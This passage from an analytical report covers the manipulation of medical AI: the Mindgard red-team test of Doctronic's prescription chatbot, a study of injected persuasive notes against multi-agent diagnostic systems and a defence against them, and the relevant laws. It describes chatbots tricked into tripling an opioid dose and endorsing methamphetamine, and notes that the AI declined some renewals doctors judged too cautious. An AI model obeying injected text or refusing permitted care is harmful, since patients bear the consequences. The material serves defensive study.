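2. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the case to a doctor.

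The system may renew only 192 listed drugs. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

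Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that 500 cases is a small number, and that agreeing with clinicians in a structured evaluation doesn't show that a system can withstand deliberate manipulation.

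### What the testers achieved

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* first reported that testers from Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security tools, got the chatbot to treat fake regulatory announcements as genuine. It then repeated false claims about vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and tripled the dose of the opioid OxyContin. Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career".

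Most of the false guidance affected only the session in which the testers had supplied it. However, SC Media reports that the tripled dose could enter a visit note, which could then go to a human clinician for approval. Doctronic's chatbot can write this note as a summary of the conversation in the standard SOAP format, which records what the patient reports, what the examination and tests show, the clinician's assessment and the plan.

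Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. According to Mindgard, the second ticket was also closed within two days.

### The replies from Doctronic and Utah

Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, argued in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* that Mindgard had found no new risk, because people can manipulate any language model this way.

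They also pointed out that Mindgard had tested a different version. The Utah system takes medications from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases and refers unusual behaviour to a doctor. Pavelle said the Utah system would have rejected similar prompts. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could not prove or disprove that another version existed. Doctronic's argument is convincing for the dose checks, because they run outside the language model and a persuasive message cannot change them. It is less convincing for the interview, where a model still has to judge whether the patient's answers justify a renewal.

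Pavelle told Axios that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains. This is a good answer to the OxyContin example. He also doubted that there was a large black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs on Utah's list. But a wrong renewal can do harm even if nobody resells the drug. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diabetes drug glimepiride, which can seriously harm a patient whose health has changed since the last prescription.

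The founders also stressed that the manipulation was limited to a single session and did not affect other users. That is true of the conversation, but a note generated during the session can remain after it ends.

They also argued that the chatbot cannot prescribe. A user can make it promise a drug, but it cannot alter the code that issues prescriptions, and outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription first. Oskowitz said a second AI system also monitors conversations for risky behaviour. He added that people die every year because they cannot get their medicines, so delaying automation also does harm.

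Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy told MedCity News that it took the report seriously and had required several layers of safeguards, including review by physicians, because it knew of such risks before the launch. The office concluded in a later update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that these safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

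This conclusion is limited in scope because typical users don't attack chatbots. A patient who manipulates the system mainly endangers themselves, and could also do so by lying to a human doctor. Prompt injection adds more danger when someone else supplies the false text without the patient's knowledge.

### Would a doctor notice a false line?

If the chatbot cannot prescribe, patients' safety depends on the person who reads its note. Most doctors would probably question a tripled dose of OxyContin, but they would have less reason to question "no bleeding" in the note of a patient on a blood thinner, because most such notes include it.

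Prescription renewals usually get little attention. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient. A busy doctor who has heard that the system's treatment plans match clinicians' 99.2% of the time may check a renewal even less closely.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the best available figures on the reviews, which cover the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

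The doctors questioned about one recommendation in eleven, so they evidently did not approve everything automatically. But they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information included a false line and the doctor believed it, the doctor would approve the renewal and the case would count as agreement. A high agreement rate therefore cannot show that doctors catch manipulated notes. Utah could test this by adding known errors to some practice notes and counting how many the reviewers find. The reviewers are Doctronic's employees, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

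Earlier cases suggest that professional review would miss some errors. Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts appear to have influenced what doctors prescribed, and radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment missed most of the erased tumours even after a warning. Neither case involved a chatbot's note, so they show that professional review can fail but not how often it would miss errors in such notes.

Review after the fact offers less protection. If doctors check a random share p of renewals, the chance that they check none of n manipulated ones is

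(1 − p)ⁿ

If ten renewals are manipulated, the chance that doctors check none of them is 60% when they check a random 5% of all renewals and 35% when they check 10%. Even if a doctor checks a manipulated renewal, the patient may already have started taking the drug.

People who ask a public chatbot for advice have no one to check it unless they choose to see a doctor. Attacks do not seem to be among their main worries. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 Reddit posts about such concerns. About 32% were mainly about human oversight, and 0.24% were about the security of AI agents and automated workflows. Clinicians as well as patients wrote the posts, which show what people worry about but not whether they follow wrong advice.

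### The pilot since the test

About three months after the launch, Utah's AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. The office also relayed Doctronic's own analyses, which rated disagreements between the AI and its reviewers as posing anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board nevertheless asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable justification for the first phase, but it does not apply to the later phases, in which patients receive drugs before any doctor has reviewed the case.

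*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the programme, however, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare also said doctors would check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires them to check all cases in that phase.

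According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah has since removed one drug from the list and strengthened the requirements for access to patients' electronic records. Such access would let a reviewer compare the chatbot's note with an independent source. It could also expose the AI to more text written by other people, which might contain an injection.

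By October 2026, Utah had four such pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion's and Doctronic's systems may only renew existing prescriptions, while Nolla's writes initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

### Why models confuse data with instructions

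An ordinary program stores a patient's name in a field and never runs it as a command, whatever the patient types there. A language model has no such separation. It calculates

P(next token | operator's instructions, patient's message, documents)

where everything after the bar forms one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. This makes it less likely that the model will obey a command in a document, but it doesn't make it impossible. Armitage (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks*, an essay by a British GP, calls the problem an inherent vulnerability of healthcare AI agents.

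Prompt injection is harder to solve in medicine because real records are full of legitimate instructions. A surgeon may write that a patient should stop taking a blood thinner before an operation, and a good assistant should take that into account. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would therefore be less useful and possibly dangerous. An attacker can also avoid instructions and just state that experts recommend a certain treatment.

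Many people can add such text. A patient can type it into a chat or upload it in a document, perhaps to obtain a drug. A referring clinic can pass it on in a letter without knowing it is false, and clinicians often spread it further by copying earlier notes into new ones. Suppliers of guidelines or web pages can plant it there, as with the poisoned reference sources and commercial memory notes described earlier. An intruder can write it into the record. The text may also be inside a picture. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* tested this method with cancer images.

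### One false note against several AI doctors

Developers of medical AI have tried to reduce errors by having several models discuss a case, much as doctors do. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether this also protects against prompt injection. They note that a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* found that fabricated studies and guidelines could lead even recent commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments. That study tested models working alone, with no other models to correct them.

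Sakib and colleagues used 591 questions from the later stages of the US medical licensing exam. At the end of each patient's record, they added one passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the system an instruction, and the other six used persuasion. The attacker wrote the text without seeing the system's answer. An attack counted as successful if a system that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's answer.

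They tested two multi-agent systems. MDAgents assigns a case to one AI clinician or to a team, depending on its complexity, while MedAgents has specialists discuss every case until they agree. PromptArmor, which finds and removes injected text, was the strongest existing defence. The table gives the attack success rates:

| System and model | No defence | PromptArmor | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
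| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion helped a little with Qwen but made matters worse with Llama. A simplified vote shows why this can happen. If five agents each have a 20% chance of error and err independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five read the same false note, and it raises each agent's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

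Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection, reduced the attack's success against MDAgents only from 60.9% to 54.7%, and accuracy on unaltered records fell from 81.4% to 61.9%. PromptArmor and similar tools worked well against explicit instructions. However, even with the best existing defence, a note claiming that a team of specialists favoured the wrong answer succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

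### Checking opinions against findings

The new defence relies on the finding that models often have the knowledge to recognise a false claim but do not use it while answering a question. When Sakib and colleagues showed a model the injected text separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected the text in 84–89% of the cases where it had previously followed it.

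The defence therefore adds a separate check after the system has answered:

1. A small model sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model looks for any judgment that supports the system's answer. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings alone.
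4. The program deletes unsupported judgments, and the system answers again.

The separation in the first step prevents a false note from being used as evidence for itself. Averaged over all tests, the first step handled the injected text correctly in 97% of the cases where the system had followed it, the second in 96% of those that remained, and the third in 87%. Multiplying these figures gives about 81%, so roughly one successful injection in five would still get past the checks. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

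On records without an added note, the defence reduced accuracy by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It lowers accuracy more when a record contains good advice that the checking model cannot confirm. With MDAgents and Qwen, a true note from specialists raised accuracy on the exam questions from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence switched on. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence. These notes pointed directly to the correct answer, so they were more helpful than most real ones. But doctors consult specialists when they don't know the answer, and those are the cases where this defence is most likely to delete the specialist's advice. A hospital could reduce the loss by showing a doctor the disputed judgment instead of deleting it.

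Attacks also succeeded more often when Sakib and colleagues let the attacker rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers. In a test of 100 cases, these repeated attacks succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defence and 54–84% without it. All the main tests used exam questions and two openly available models. Sakib and colleagues caution that results may differ for commercial models and for real patient records, which are longer.

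The defence also accepts the findings in a record as true. If a false note recommends tripling a dose, the program can check that recommendation against the patient's condition, but if the note states that the patient already takes the tripled dose, the program treats this as a finding and leaves it in place. Catching that kind of falsehood requires comparing the record with a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the prescription database that Utah's pilot checks before it renews a drug.

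## What law and regulators require

Utah set the safeguards for Doctronic's pilot in an agreement with the company. Laws that apply more widely seldom mention manipulated data. The European Union's AI Act does, but its requirements will not apply to makers of AI medical devices until August 2028. Until then, a company's duties depend mainly on how many users its service has, whether regulators count its software as a medical device, and whether it has bought or written fake reviews.

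### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as the system is in use. High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their technical protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

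- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training, such as a downloaded language model
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself

Systems that keep learning after sale must limit the risk that biased outputs distort their future inputs. This requirement would apply to a hospital model retrained on records that its own alerts had changed.

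Article 15 does not define "appropriate" or set a pass mark. It also does not specify how strong the test attack must be. If a scan reader is right 95% of the time on ordinary images and 60% of the time on images with invisible changes, its manufacturer could raise the second figure by choosing a weaker attack. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, but these are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the article and calls for terms that match those of machine-learning research.

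### Which medical software, and from when

AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the 2026 changes kept such products in this category. Software that reads CT scans or recommends insulin doses would normally qualify.

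Practice Fusion's opioid alert probably would not have counted as an AI system under the EU AI Act, because people wrote its rules by hand and the Act is aimed at systems that infer their outputs. Article 15's protection against "unauthorised third parties" would not have applied either, since the vendor was entitled to change its own product. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include shopping or video recommenders.

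The EU postponed the requirements in July 2026. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical devices and AI in most other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
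| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

The exception for older systems is broad. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. A scan reader launched in July 2028 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without meeting Article 15. Redesigning it to resist attacks might trigger the full requirements, which gives the manufacturer a reason to leave the design unchanged.

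In the meantime, the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Unlike Article 15 of the AI Act, it does not list attacks on AI.

### Very large platforms and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies to recommenders on the largest platforms. Its strictest duties cover online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

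Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public health and consumer protection. Companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks, and whether intentional manipulation, such as through fake accounts or automated use, makes them worse. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender. Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit.

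The Commission's open case against TikTok over the Romanian election concerns these duties. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, and it needs the company's internal records to do so. The duties do not make a platform liable for every bot network it misses. A shop with two million customers has no such duties, although a few dozen fake accounts would probably affect its recommendations more than Amazon's.

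The 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over AI systems built into these very large services (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act remain the starting point for examining those systems.

### The FDA's rules for connected devices

In December 2022, the US Congress added cybersecurity requirements for medical devices to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in section 524B. The requirements cover "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Applicants seeking to sell one must show the FDA how it meets the requirements. They need a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a way to deliver updates, and a software bill of materials, which lists every software component and, according to RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance*, where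 it came from.

In February 2026, the FDA (2026) issued revised guidance recommending how to design devices and document their security. DLA Piper (2026) describes the revision as a technical update to match new quality-management rules. The recommendations also cover devices that companies can sell without an application, according to Innolitics' *2026 Cybersecurity Guidance*. The guidance is not binding, unlike section 524B. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns that poor device security can also lead to claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

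These requirements suit the attack on a glucose sensor's Bluetooth connection better than they suit data poisoning. A bill of materials lists software, but not the millions of documents or patient records used to train a model, and a poisoned model can run on a device that nobody has broken into. The FDA addressed this gap in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It asked manufacturers to consider threats including data poisoning and model evasion, and to describe where training data came from. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on how it will update a model and test each new version. Such a plan could include checking for poisoned data before retraining.

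Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. That duty helps only if someone suspects the device, which is unlikely after a single false glucose reading.

### Decision support outside device review

Much clinical decision support never reaches the FDA. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

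1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, and software for patients fails the third. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device. Practice Fusion's alert could plausibly have met all four conditions, since it used pain scores and diagnoses to suggest options to a doctor.

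The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can catch a bad one. This works if the software misapplies a guideline, but less well if the guideline itself omits what a sponsor wanted left out, or if the lactate result in the record is false, because the doctor reviews the same false number.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) reports that more products can now reach the market without review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said that it added conditions Congress had not written and held back useful software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*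 that the FDA, unusually, made these changes without asking for public comment.

### Fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. As National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) summarises it, businesses may not:

- write, buy, sell or publish fake reviews
- pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- let managers or employees post reviews without disclosing the connection
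- run supposedly independent review sites for their own products
- suppress bad reviews and present the rest as representative
- buy or sell fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views

The first two prohibitions cover the Amazon sellers who refunded shoppers for five-star reviews. The civil penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). If a court counted 100 bought reviews as 100 violations, the maximum would be about $5.3 million. But the rule exempts platforms that merely host other people's reviews, so it doesn't require Amazon to look for bought reviews.

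Enforcement started slowly and has been modest compared with the large fake-review market that He and colleagues found on Facebook. The FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December 2025, which Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the agency's first public action under the rule. In April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. It alleged that they rewarded customers for five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones, and used invented social media profiles to praise the product. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews of them.

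The United Kingdom goes further by requiring businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, imposes this duty and bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

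### A chatbot that repeats planted misinformation

Suppose someone publishes false articles about a vaccine, and a chatbot finds them and tells patients that the vaccine is dangerous. The company's duties depend on where it operates and what it sells the chatbot for:

| Chatbot | Main duty, and who has it | What a regulator would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant in the EU, such as ChatGPT | OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks | OpenAI handled the risk of planted health claims inadequately |
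| Medical chatbot in the EU | The manufacturer must meet device law now, and Article 15 from August 2028 | The product is unsafe or, later, lacks appropriate protection |
| Medical chatbot in the US | The manufacturer must meet the FDA's device requirements | The company intended a medical use and broke those requirements |
| General assistant in the US | None of the US rules above clearly applies | The company made deceptive claims about its accuracy, under general consumer law |

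The first row is new. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the legal classification should depend on what the service does for its users. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is less clear how far the duties extend to answers drawn only from training data. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision.

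One wrong answer would prove little under any of these laws. A regulator would first need records of what the chatbot told people, how often and for how long. It would then have to trace the claim to its source. If the chatbot searched the web, its logs may record which articles it read. If the claim came from training data, the company would have to search an enormous collection of text, and even finding the articles would not prove they caused the answer.

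The regulator would also need to know what the company had tested and when it learned of the problem. ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania in April 2024, weeks after the hoax began, would be weak evidence of negligence, but the same answers a year after *Nature* exposed the hoax would be much stronger evidence.

Article 15 lists attacks on training data and on inputs, but not on the documents a model retrieves. A regulator could argue that a planted article is an input designed to cause a mistake, or that the list is not exhaustive. The company could reply that nobody exploited a vulnerability in its system, because the attacker only published an article on a public website. No court has tested either reading. None of these laws imposes a duty on the person who planted the articles, unless the text is a fake review.

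### Stricter duties, cost and delay

The sharpest dispute in Europe is over whether the AI Act should apply directly to AI medical devices. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted the Act's requirements to apply only through the device laws, as the EU has now done for machinery. The EU's member states opposed this for medical devices, and they prevailed in May 2026 (MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026)).

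MedTech Europe argues that two sets of rules add paperwork and slow patients' access to new products without making the products safer. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives as examples software that detects cancer in tissue samples and AI-enabled glucose monitors, whose makers already have to demonstrate safety under device law. The delay in the standards supports part of this argument, since a company cannot efficiently prove that it meets a requirement nobody has yet specified. The EU gave the resulting burden as a reason for postponing the rules.

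Health Action International, a campaign group, replied in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. The glucose monitor is a poor example for the industry's side, because Elnawawy and colleagues found that the makers of the US-approved products they examined rarely considered connected devices. European device law may be stricter in practice, but after that finding it is hard to assume that ordinary device review catches false sensor readings.

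The dispute has moved to a revision of the medical device laws. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make those laws the main framework for medical AI. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

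A single assessment under device law could address the complaint about duplication and still protect patients if it included tests for poisoned data and altered inputs. These tests need not be expensive. The AI agents in Eniolade's experiment cost very little to run, although they examined small models. A real assessment would also need clinicians, documentation and an independent reviewer. Those costs are easier to justify for software that sets insulin doses than for software that suggests appointment times.
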